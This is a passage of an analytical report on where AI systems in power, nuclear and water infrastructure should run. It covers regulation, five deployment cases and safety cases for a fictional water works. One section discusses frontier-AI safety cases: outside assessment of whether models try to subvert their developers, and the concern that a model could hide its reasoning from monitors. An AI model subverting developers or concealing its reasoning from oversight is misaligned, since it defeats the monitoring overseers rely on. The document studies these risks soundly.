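Whether an AI system falls under the standards depends largely on a 15-minute test. A device counts as critical if its loss or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes of the device being needed or misused. A model that forecasts which transformer will need repair next month normally wouldn't count as critical, so the utility could run it in a provider's cloud. A model that opens and closes breakers would count as critical even if the utility kept a spare, because the test ignores backups.

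Using a cloud service makes compliance harder, even for models that pass. The utility must control physical access to the critical equipment, check the criminal records of people with access, and assess security updates at least every 35 days. To do this, it must be able to identify the equipment, but a cloud company moves a customer's work among thousands of shared servers. The company is also unlikely to let each utility vet its staff. As a result, a well-protected utility may still be unable to prove its security to an auditor.

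Since January 2024, revised standards have made it easier for utilities to store sensitive information about critical equipment in the cloud, as long as they control who can read it. Whether utilities should run critical functions there is still in dispute. NERC opened a project on third-party cloud services in 2023. Supporters of a change can argue that vendors are moving their best security and forecasting tools to the cloud, which will leave utilities that can't use it with older products. But utilities that share a provider could all lose service at the same time. Having an independent auditor certify the provider would solve the problem of proof, but it would not reduce that shared risk.

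### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes tools used solely for cyber security.

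The dosing model is hard to classify. The works can run without it, and the second sensor guards against its worst errors, but a bad forecast could still weaken the treatment of drinking water. A cautious provider would treat the model as high-risk. A model that only schedules pump maintenance would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and protect the system against tampering with its data or model. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require or restrict an internet connection.

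The Act does, however, require the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life. At the isolated works, this monitoring would depend on how often staff carried records out. Isolation therefore makes some of the required oversight harder, although the Act does not specify how to do it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to critical infrastructure. For systems already in use when the duties begin, the duties generally apply only if the design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a later deadline. An operator could therefore postpone compliance by installing a model early and leaving it unchanged, even if the river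 changed and the model needed retraining.

The EU's NIS2 directive already obliges member states to require risk management and incident reporting from most medium-sized and large suppliers of energy and drinking water. Security measures must be proportionate to the risk, so an operator has to be able to justify connecting an AI system to the internet but doesn't need permission to do so.

### Water in the United States

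The US has strict rules for drinking water but very few for the computers that control its treatment. At a treatment works that draws from a river, the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours, whether an operator, a simple controller or a cloud-hosted model chose the dose. The fictional works' second sensor closes the outlet valve at the same level.

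The main federal requirement for computer security at water systems comes from a 2018 law, under which every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its electronic and automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. It must review both every five years and certify to the EPA that it has done so. The assessment must consider a controller connected to an open modem, for example, but the law doesn't specify what the operator must do about it. Some states, such as New Jersey, have additional requirements.

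About four in five of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small for the federal duty to apply. Braham, the Minnesota town where the treatment plant's pump stopped during the July attacks, has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

The EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to examine cyber security during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They objected that the agency had imposed a new duty without following rulemaking procedure, and that small utilities could not afford the consequences. A federal court suspended the policy that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

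The advice to water utilities is much stricter than the law. Both CI Fortify and the UK's connectivity principles urge operators to control their outside connections and be able to cut them. The table shows how the binding rules and the nuclear guide would apply to the three designs if the fictional water works were subject to all of them.

| Rules | Connected | One-way link outward | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
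| US nuclear guide, for the most protected equipment | Doesn't fit the recommended network | Fits, with other controls | Fits, with equally careful protection |
| CIP standards, for medium-impact equipment | Possible, but compliance is hard to prove for a cloud-hosted model | Allowed, with fewer network duties | Allowed, with fewer network duties |
| EU AI Act, if the model is a safety component | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the provider still has to monitor performance |
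| US federal water law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Why are nuclear rules stricter?

The obvious reason is the size of the worst accident. A large radioactive release can make land uninhabitable for decades, so even a small reduction in its probability can justify an expensive barrier. A poisoned or interrupted water supply can also kill, but a small waterworks can harm only the people it serves, and the damage usually ends sooner.

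What a regulator can require also depends on the number of sites. The US has about 55 nuclear power stations. If a thorough yearly inspection took two people two weeks, those stations would need about five full-time inspectors, while 50,000 water systems would need around 4,400. A regulator can read and approve a detailed plan for each nuclear site, but a rule for small water works has to be simple enough to check quickly.

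Licensing gives the nuclear regulator a further advantage, because a reactor may not run without a licence and other power stations can usually replace its output for a while. A town's only water works has no substitute, so closing it for a security failure could do more harm than the failure itself. A state can fine the water works, but the customers end up paying the fine.

The sectors differ just as much in what they can afford. Suppose a one-way link, a local server and the staff to maintain them cost $200,000 a year. For a reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, this adds about 0.0025 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A water system with 100,000 households would have to charge each of them $2 a year, and one with 500 households would have to charge $400. In its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies that no company that owns a nuclear plant counts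 as a small entity under federal law, whereas most water systems would.

The nuclear rules therefore don't suit small water works as they stand, but the principle of scaling protection to consequences still applies. Under that principle, small works would still have some duties. The July attacks disrupted dozens of towns with one simple method, and assessing each town separately would miss that combined harm. A short list of binding duties, such as keeping controllers off the open internet, would cost little and be easy to check from outside with public search tools.

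A nuclear-style rule could also do harm if small utilities copied only the isolation. Unlike a nuclear plant, a utility with two employees may have nobody on site who can notice drift.

### Objections from operators

Even nuclear operators, who can best afford to comply, complain that the rules cover too much. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for the nuclear rule to be narrowed, chiefly to digital equipment that could directly cause reactor core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) refused seven years later. The institute's complaint has some merit, since documenting harmless devices leaves less time for dangerous ones. But attackers often enter through equipment that looks harmless. The leased line at Davis-Besse served a software consultant, and a narrow list of dangerous devices might not have included it.

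The 2026 proposal goes further in responding to the complaint about cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily future savings are discounted. Most of the package concerns matters such as guards, drug tests and background checks, so these figures reveal little about the cost of cyber security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the clear aim is to save reactor owners money and that plants would become easier to attack. It criticizes the changes to plant security in general and doesn't show that the cuts to the cyber controls in particular would be dangerous.

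For the grid and for water, the stronger objection is feasibility. A utility cannot inspect a cloud company's servers, and a small waterworks cannot hire a security engineer if none wants to live in the area. If the law requires proof that such operators can't produce, they may give up a useful AI system or connect one without telling anybody. An unreported connection is worse, because nobody will check it or know to disconnect it in a crisis.

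## What have operators chosen?

Most of these rules leave operators some freedom to decide where an AI system runs. Operators may connect a system less the more equipment it can control, or they may care mostly about secrecy and keep a system on site when it handles confidential data. Five systems, the oldest of which began controlling equipment in 2018, allow a rough test of both explanations.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon

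Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant, and uses an AI system called Neutron Enterprise to search the plant's records. The records run to about 2 billion pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The start-up Atomic Canyon built the system on models that turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. An engineer can ask about a valve in ordinary words, without knowing its part number, and the software returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

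Neutron Enterprise can't operate anything. It writes short summaries that may be wrong, but it doesn't change the documents it summarizes, as The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) points out. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". But executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the software might eventually play a more direct role in plant operations.

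PG&E runs Neutron Enterprise on eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant, without cloud access. Atomic Canyon trained the models on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, using about 53 million pages of public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because the records were public, it could train the models there without taking any of the plant's own documents off the site. Oak Ridge describes the software as running behind a company's firewall. A firewall normally guards a network connection, so the system is local but may not be isolated.

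PG&E chose this design mainly to keep sensitive documents on site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also mentions cyber security and export control rules, which limit what technical information may leave the country.

The published results are limited. PG&E estimates that its staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, says the return on the time invested is very high, but the Oak Ridge article doesn't report how many hours were saved. Regular use began in August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026). A consultant to that committee saw a demonstration in December and reported no significant safety concerns, but he advised the committee to review PG&E's plans for AI frequently.

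Nuclear operators in Sweden and Finland likewise keep AI servers on company premises, and staff are allowed to access them only over the company network, according to Sütfeld and Thore. The servers may be in an office building away from the plant, so these systems are also local but not isolated. National and European rules don't prescribe this arrangement, and each company's security staff decide what the general legal duties require. Using a local model can also create a legal problem, because the licence for Meta's Llama 2 prohibits use in the nuclear industry, though few other licences do.

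Some newer AI products for nuclear plants use data from the equipment itself. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026), an American company that develops on-premises AI for nuclear plants, launched a system that combines sensor readings with work orders and operators' logs to help engineers diagnose alarms. The company reports that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, but gives no figures.

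A month later Atomic Canyon (2026) launched NIVA, an assistant for North American nuclear plants that searches material including the industry's shared records of past operating problems. Because plants already share these records, secrecy is a weaker reason to keep searches of them on site. The company plans to test a troubleshooting function later in the year. AI has been offered this year at nearly all of the 94 American reactors and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

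### Cooling Google's data centres

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat from Google's servers. In 2016, an AI system recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. The operators found that checking and entering the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself.

Google and its sister company DeepMind described the new arrangement that year. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how combinations of settings would affect energy use. Software rejects any combination whose prediction is too uncertain or that breaks the operators' safety limits, and sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The local control system checks those settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and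 the local controls go back to their ordinary rules.

The data centre sends readings to the cloud service and receives settings back, as the connected water works does. An intruder who took over the cloud service could remove the check there, but not the one in the data centre.

Google chose this design to save energy and relieve its operators. It reported that the AI cut the energy used for cooling by 12% at first and by about 30% after some months, as the model learned from more data. These figures date from 2018 and may not describe the system Google runs now. Google also kept the AI within narrower limits than the equipment required, giving up some savings for reliability. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of 9% and 13% in later trials at two other sites, though neither these figures nor the earlier ones measure safety.

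A water utility couldn't copy all of this. Google owns the data centre, the model and the cloud, so its readings never reach another company and no outside provider can withdraw the service. Mistakes also have different consequences, since overheating mostly harms servers and the services that run on them, while badly treated water can make people ill.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons, uses OpenAI's o3 and related models for national security research. The computer that runs them assists with studies of how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. This is scientific work, and the models do not control plant equipment.

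Los Alamos National Laboratory runs AI models on Venado, one of its own supercomputers, which moved to a classified network in 2025. In August of that year, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado and that researchers at the country's other nuclear weapons laboratories would share the machine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Data therefore crosses the site boundary, but only over the classified network. Like the Pentagon's AI on classified networks, Venado is closed to the public but not strictly isolated.

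Secrecy explains this design. Los Alamos National Laboratory had always planned to move Venado to its secure network, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Venado first spent about a year on other scientific projects. The laboratory moved it when its work became secret, although the computer had gained no new power over equipment. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about the results.

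### A distillation column in Japan

AI seldom controls an industrial process directly. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes most current uses as additions to conventional control systems. One exception was a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, at a Japanese chemical plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. Operators adjusted some of the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers had not coped well with its changing conditions. In early 2022, an AI system from the equipment maker Yokogawa controlled those valves for 35 days.

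Engineers trained the system on a simulated plant by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns to repeat those that score well. It has more direct control than the dosing model at the water works, because it moves valves itself instead of just changing a set point.

Yokogawa sells this technology for industrial computers that sit beside the equipment, so the model can run without a cloud. Speed is also a reason to run such a model on site. Yokogawa's announcements about the ENEOS column give little detail about network links, so the system was probably local but may not have been isolated. The companies wanted steadier product quality, lower energy use and less manual work.

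Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials reported in 2023 that, over nearly a year of operation, AI control had used 40% less steam than manual control, and ENEOS Materials adopted the AI permanently. In September 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its AI controllers were working together at a Saudi Aramco gas plant, where they had cut the use of steam and of a gas-cleaning chemical by 10 to 15%. All these figures come from companies with an interest in the product's success.

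Liu and colleagues consider it too risky for AI to control equipment directly in real time. They propose that an AI agent should write an ordinary control program, which then runs the equipment without the AI. In their demonstration, an agent wrote, installed and started programs for a sorting line, and nobody intervened after giving it the task. Three coloured lights wired to a hobbyist computer represented the motor, sensor and robot arm.

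The agent's software ran on a small PC with 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the language model it used, DeepSeek V4, so the model presumably ran elsewhere. A plant with this design could disconnect from the internet once the program was finished. But the design lets the agent reprogram a controller, and any mistake in the program will recur every time it runs. Liu and colleagues list proving the programs correct as an unsolved problem.

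### Solar forecasts for the British grid

The National Energy System Operator balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. Its control room uses an AI model developed by Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, to forecast solar power. The model combines satellite images of clouds with weather forecasts to predict how much electricity the country's solar panels will produce over the next few hours.

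Engineers use the forecast to decide how much other generation to keep ready. It can't start a power station or open a breaker, but a bad forecast can still cause trouble. If it predicts 8 gigawatts and unexpected cloud cuts the output to 6, engineers have to find 2 gigawatts at short notice.

Open Climate Fix's model runs in the cloud and sends its forecasts to the grid operator's control room. It doesn't need access to the control room's equipment, because its main inputs come from satellites and weather services. An on-site copy would still need a constant supply of outside data and would protect few secrets, since Open Climate Fix publishes much of its code. The organisation reports smaller errors than the grid operator's earlier forecasts, which should let engineers keep fewer gas power stations on standby.

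### Authority or secrecy?

Diablo Canyon's operator kept its document search off the cloud, while Google used the cloud for its cooling system. We would expect the opposite if operators reduced connection as a system's authority increased. The table shows how well each of the two explanations fits each system.

| System | What it may command | Where the model runs | Does authority explain the choice? | Does secrecy explain it? |
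|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon document search | Nothing | On site | No | Yes, the documents are sensitive |
| Google's cooling | Cooling equipment, within limits | Google's own cloud | No | Unclear, since the data stays inside the company |
| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | Nothing | Classified network | No | Yes, the research is secret |
| ENEOS distillation column | Valves | Probably on site | Yes | Unclear, since speed may matter more |
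| British solar forecast | Nothing | Cloud | Yes | Yes, little of the data is secret |

Authority explains two of the five choices. Secrecy explains three and is consistent with the other two. This is modest support for the secrecy explanation, because coin tosses would also get all three right one time in eight.

Another possible explanation is that operators run a model wherever its data already is. That would fit Diablo Canyon, whose records were at the plant, and the solar forecast, whose data comes from outside. It doesn't explain why Google sends readings from its data centres to a model in the cloud, or why Los Alamos moved an existing computer to another network.

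The authority explanation may also look weaker than it is, because operators who worry most about AI moving equipment tend not to let it. Some of the Nordic employees whom Sütfeld and Thore interviewed were very sceptical of AI in safety-critical roles, and Lauderdale rejects AI control of a reactor for now. Such operators never have to decide whether to connect an AI controller, so the cases that would best support the explanation don't exist.

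The amount of authority an AI system has does seem to affect how operators check it. When Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control, it kept the model in the cloud and had both the cloud software and the local controls check every setting. Operators of advisory systems rely more on people. At Diablo Canyon, for example, staff are expected to confirm that the AI system's search results are correct.

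Nuclear operators prefer local AI mostly to protect documents. The dosing model doesn't need any documents, so their preference is weak evidence that the water works should isolate it. Google's system is a closer precedent because, like the dosing model, it sends settings remotely to a controller that can reject them. It shows that such a design can work, but not how well it would withstand an attack.

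### Five cases and no accident rates

Five systems can't represent all industrial AI, and these five are unusually well publicised. Companies announce successful projects far more readily than abandoned ones, and they seldom publish network diagrams, which would help attackers. Operators, suppliers and their partners reported nearly all the results, which mostly concern energy, time or accuracy.

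No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many industrial sites run AI locally and how many use the cloud. The figure for American reactors shows how many accepted AI but not where it runs. A survey would also have to ask about more than the server's location, because an operator could truthfully answer "on site" about a model that its supplier maintains over the internet.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates between connected and isolated AI systems either, and a few successful deployments can't replace one. If systems run for a combined *n* years without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on their accident rate is about 3/*n* a year. If each of the five systems had run for three years without an accident, their combined 15 years would rule out only rates above 0.2 a year, or one accident every five years. To show that connected systems have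 fewer than one accident in 1,000 years of operation, operators would need about 3,000 accident-free years, such as 300 plants running for a decade, and as many again for isolated systems.

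## How would the safety cases compare for one plant?

An operator can't wait 3,000 years for accident records before choosing a design. Builders of nuclear reactors had the same problem, so they made safety cases, which are arguments from a plant's design, tests and procedures that it would be acceptably safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

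### From the top claim down to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the AI dosing system is acceptably safe for setting the chlorine dose at this works". A reviewer can't tell whether the operator has shown this until someone defines "acceptably". Suppose the operator and the health authority agree that it means no more than one harmful dose in 200 years.

The top claim then breaks down into testable sub-claims. One might be that the second chlorine sensor cuts power to the dosing pump in at least 99 of 100 overdoses. The evidence could be 300 tests in a row without a failure. By the rule used earlier for accident rates, that would put the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure at about 3/300, or 0.01. At one test a month this would take 25 years, so the operator would probably have to use records from other waterworks with the same sensor, and explain why their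 water and maintenance are similar enough for the records to count.

That explanation, which connects the evidence to the claim, is called the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case framework for leaving it out. The framework puts evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

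The safety case also lists its assumptions. At the water works, these might be that technicians never use the same laptop on the controller and the second sensor, and that nobody gives the dosing model new tools. If an assumption stops being true, the staff can see which parts of the case no longer hold.

Finally, the authors look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the pump kept running. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the technicians always warned the control room before a test and the operators then cleaned the sensor, the 300 successes would be poor evidence of how a dirty sensor behaves. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025),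 the top claim lacks support until the authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on these models, such as a firm that sells waterworks an AI agent for chemical dosing.

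On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in came to light, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The proposal calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

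The proposal includes a formal search for defeaters, or holes in the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a different team member looks for these holes and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Once started, a run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

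The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by OpenAI or its customers. A complete safety case of this kind could therefore still give a water works no reason to connect the model to a dosing pump. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list omits any risks its writers didn't think of. The list of four routes to harm at the water works has the same weakness.

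According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by mid-November and now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. But it concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, so it also monitors the models. OpenAI therefore treats isolation as one sub-claim among several, and a plant should do the same.

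OpenAI has also asked four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

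The last two claims depend on each other. If a model could hide its reasoning, a log with no recorded attempts would be weak evidence that there had been none. Similarly, an isolated waterworks that has never monitored its network would have only weak evidence for a claim that nobody has ever broken into it.

### Do authors confirm what they want to believe?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Feakins and colleagues discuss two criticisms of safety cases for AI. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort what their authors believe, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Bowen and co-authors object that a developer can stop testing once it has a single compelling case.

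Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly. Engineers are supposed to start the case when they start the design, gather evidence throughout, and keep revising it until they retire the system. They already call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". But Feakins and colleagues partly agree with the critics about frontier AI, where most published work argues that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers test against bird strikes but trust mainly because of decisions made throughout the design.

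This reply is convincing about what a safety case should be, but it doesn't show that a utility with a deadline and an impatient supplier would write one that way. The existence of the term "paper safety" suggests that many have not.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that confirmation bias is a natural worry, since people who write a safety case set out to support the system. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive near the end. The paper proposes documenting the search for defeaters as part of the case from the start, and writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. At the isolated water works, the manager could give one engineer a week to argue that the dosing system is not acceptably safe. The engineer might begin by asking who last compared the forecasts with the outlet readings, and when.

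There is little evidence so far on how well such remedies work. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) find that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for recording them. The paper proposes a standard card and demonstrates it on two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses published safety cases to classify defeaters. A small utility could use the categories as a list of prompts, but the paper leaves testing with users to later work. Neither paper shows that engineers who search for defeaters end up with safer plants. A written case does at least let someone who distrusts the conclusion find the step they disagree with.

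### The CSIRO checklist

An author can also overlook a whole subject. An August 2026 survey of 226 sources by Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, can help prevent this. They divide the security risks of frontier AI in critical infrastructure into five dimensions: new capabilities, hidden ways in through data and suppliers, spread between systems, loss of effective human control, and organisations' capacity to respond. They also derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful in a plant that runs continuously and can rarely stop for tests. They wrote the criteria for large general-purpose models and say that they are "not a complete compliance framework", but most of them also apply to a small dosing model.

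The first criterion is the time from the start of an incident to its containment. Suppose an intruder at the connected works lowers the dose by 0.05 milligrams per litre every 15 minutes, the fastest change the controller allows. An alarm sounds after 20 minutes. The operator takes 15 minutes to rule out a faulty sensor, the supervisor takes 10 to answer the phone, and the switch to ordinary dosing takes 5. After these 50 minutes, the dose has dropped three times, from 1.0 to 0.85. Letting the operator switch without the supervisor's permission would save 10 minutes. A perfect alarm would save only 5, because the first drop comes at minute 15.

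By the second criterion, an explanation is useful if it helps an operator decide whether to trust the AI or override it. A message that the river is cloudier than anything in the training data and that ordinary dosing is available helps a tired operator more than a chart of how much each input influenced the forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. A technician can test a water sample by hand in any of the three designs.

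Thapa and colleagues want the third criterion, robustness against attackers, to cover combined attacks, because researchers usually test attacks one at a time. The band might hold against a hijacked model, and the second sensor might work after someone tampers with the controller. Neither result shows what happens if an attacker miscalibrates the second sensor and then lowers the dose during a storm.

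On supplier risk, the fourth criterion, the designs differ in how they return to an earlier model. The one-way and isolated works keep the old version on site, while the connected works needs its provider to restore it. Thapa and colleagues stress that signatures and component lists can't prove that a model behaves safely in any of the three designs.

The last criterion is incident response. Staff should be able to quarantine a suspect model and preserve it with its inputs, logs and permissions. An engineer who deletes the model to get the plant running again destroys the best evidence of what happened. The one-way design has an advantage in preserving evidence, because an intruder inside the plant can't use the diode to erase records that have already left. An intruder outside might still reach the second archive, so that archive should use write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends for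 the records of its agents.

### The sub-claims for the three designs

Thapa and colleagues use "bounded deployment" to mean deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the effects of its mistakes can spread. All three water works place the same limits on the model's authority, so their safety cases share many sub-claims. For each design, the table gives the main sub-claim for each route to harm and marks the one that is hardest to support and matters most to the top claim.

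| Route to harm | Connected | One-way | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An intruder who takes over the provider's service can't also disable the second sensor (weakest) | Staff catch tampered models before installing them and false advice before following it | Staff catch tampered models before installing them |
| AI acting beyond its instructions | The model has no tools and can only output a set point | The same | The same |
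| Wrong answers and drift | The provider notices errors and corrects the model in time | The provider notices errors, reaches an operator by phone, and the operator acts in time (weakest) | Staff on site notice errors and correct the dose in time (weakest) |
| Loss of the AI or its link | Operators notice a lost link and can dose by hand through a storm | Operators notice a failed server and can dose by hand | The same as one-way |

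The operator of the connected works can't inspect the provider's servers, so the safety case should assume that an attacker will eventually take them over. In a storm, a dose within the band can still be too low, and then only the second sensor protects the towns. The sub-claim is weak because so much depends on that sensor, but the operator can check the sensor's wiring and the technicians' laptops without anyone's permission.

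In the one-way design, the provider's warning has to reach someone who understands it, believes it and has the authority to act. The manager could easily collect evidence on this with a test call. The provider would phone at three in the morning with an invented fault, and the manager would time how long the night operator takes to check the readings and start ordinary dosing.

The isolated works needs a person to compare the forecasts with the outlet readings every week. The obvious defeater is that this person might retire, fall ill, or stop checking after two years without a problem. An alarm that compares them automatically would partly address this, though somebody would still have to maintain it. Without the alarm, the sub-claim depends on someone keeping up the weekly check for as long as the equipment is in use.

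The second row is strong in all three designs only because the dosing model is so simple. If the supplier replaced it with an AI agent that could also search manuals and file work orders, the claim that the model has no tools would be false, and the operator would need a new argument.

### How often would a harmful dose reach the towns?

Each design is stronger on one route and weaker on another, so the sub-claims do not show which is safest. A calculation can compare the designs, but it needs some numbers that nobody knows. Every input below is invented, and only the order of the three designs on each input is based on the evidence about attacks and drift.

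Let *a* be the number of attacks a year that reach the dosing command and would cause a harmful dose if the protection system did nothing. Let *m* be the number of model errors a year that would do the same. The protection system fails when the works needs it with probability *q* = 0.01. An attack also disables it with probability *b*. The yearly frequency of harmful doses that reach the towns is then

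*F* = *a* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*) + *m* × *q*

The first term covers attacks. An attack causes harm if it disables the protection system, or if it leaves that system intact but the system fails by chance. The second term has no *b* because a drifting model doesn't tamper with sensors.

With *b* = 0.1, the connected works has 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 harmful doses a year from attacks and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 from model errors. The total is 0.0129 a year, or about one harmful dose every 78 years. The table gives the results for all three.

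| Design | *a* | *m* | *F* if *b* = 0.1 | *F* if *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0129 | 0.0030 |
| One-way | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0041 | 0.0031 |
| Isolated | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.0065 | 0.0061 |

If one attack in ten also disables the protection system, only the one-way works meets the target of at most one harmful dose in 200 years (0.005 a year). If no attack can disable it, the connected works also meets the target, with a slightly lower frequency of harmful doses than the one-way works. The isolated works misses the target in both cases.

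### Independent protection

The connected works is safer than the isolated works when *b* is below about 0.03, because its provider corrects errors sooner. Above that, the isolated works is safer because fewer attackers get in. The one-way works is safer than the connected works if attackers can disable the protection system in more than about one in 900 attacks, and safer than the isolated works if they can do so in fewer than about 60% of attacks.

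At the connected works, making the second sensor fully independent cuts the frequency of harmful doses by about three quarters, from 0.0129 to 0.0030. Halving the number of attacks while leaving *b* at 0.1 would reduce it only to about 0.0075. A separate laptop for the protection system may therefore be worth more than an expensive improvement to the relay. At the isolated works, the same laptop reduces the frequency by only about 8%, because few attacks there reach the protection system.

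Improving the sensor's reliability has the opposite effect and helps the isolated works more. Suppose better sensors reduced *q* from 0.01 to 0.001 while *b* stayed at 0.1. The isolated works' figure would fall from 0.0065 to 0.0011, and the connected works' only from 0.0129 to 0.0103. A reliable sensor catches nearly every model error, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can switch it off. The connected works should therefore spend first on keeping attackers away from the second sensor, and the isolated works on making that sensor more reliable.

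An operator might try to show that *b* is below 0.03 by hiring experts to attack the plant. The experts would have to fail to disable the protection system in about 100 independent attempts, by the same rule as before. Even then, a future attacker might use a method that the experts didn't know. Showing that an attacker has no path to the protection system is better evidence. If the second sensor has its own wiring and laptop, and cuts the pump's power through a relay switch with no software, an attacker on the network has nothing to connect to. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, so the operator should not simply assume that *b* is zero.

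### Drift

The isolated works does badly in the table because it has three times as many harmful errors as the connected works. If all three designs had the same error rate, *m* = 0.2, isolation would be best at both values of *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the frequencies would be 0.0129 for the connected works, 0.0031 for the one-way works and 0.0025 for the isolated works. With *b* = 0, they would be 0.0030, 0.0021 and just under 0.0021, so the difference between the last two would be too small to matter.

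Isolation is thus worse in this example only to the extent that it lets errors last longer. The isolated works could do as well as the one-way works without matching the provider's monitoring. With *b* = 0.1, it would need to reduce its harmful errors from 0.6 a year to about 0.35. A weekly check of the forecasts and an extra sensor for dissolved organic matter might achieve that. If a works can't find anyone to do the check, 0.6 a year is more realistic.

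Connection may also reduce errors less than the table assumes. If bad updates doubled the connected works' errors to 0.4 a year, its frequency with *b* = 0 would rise from 0.0030 to 0.0050, which would only just meet the target.

### What the formula leaves out

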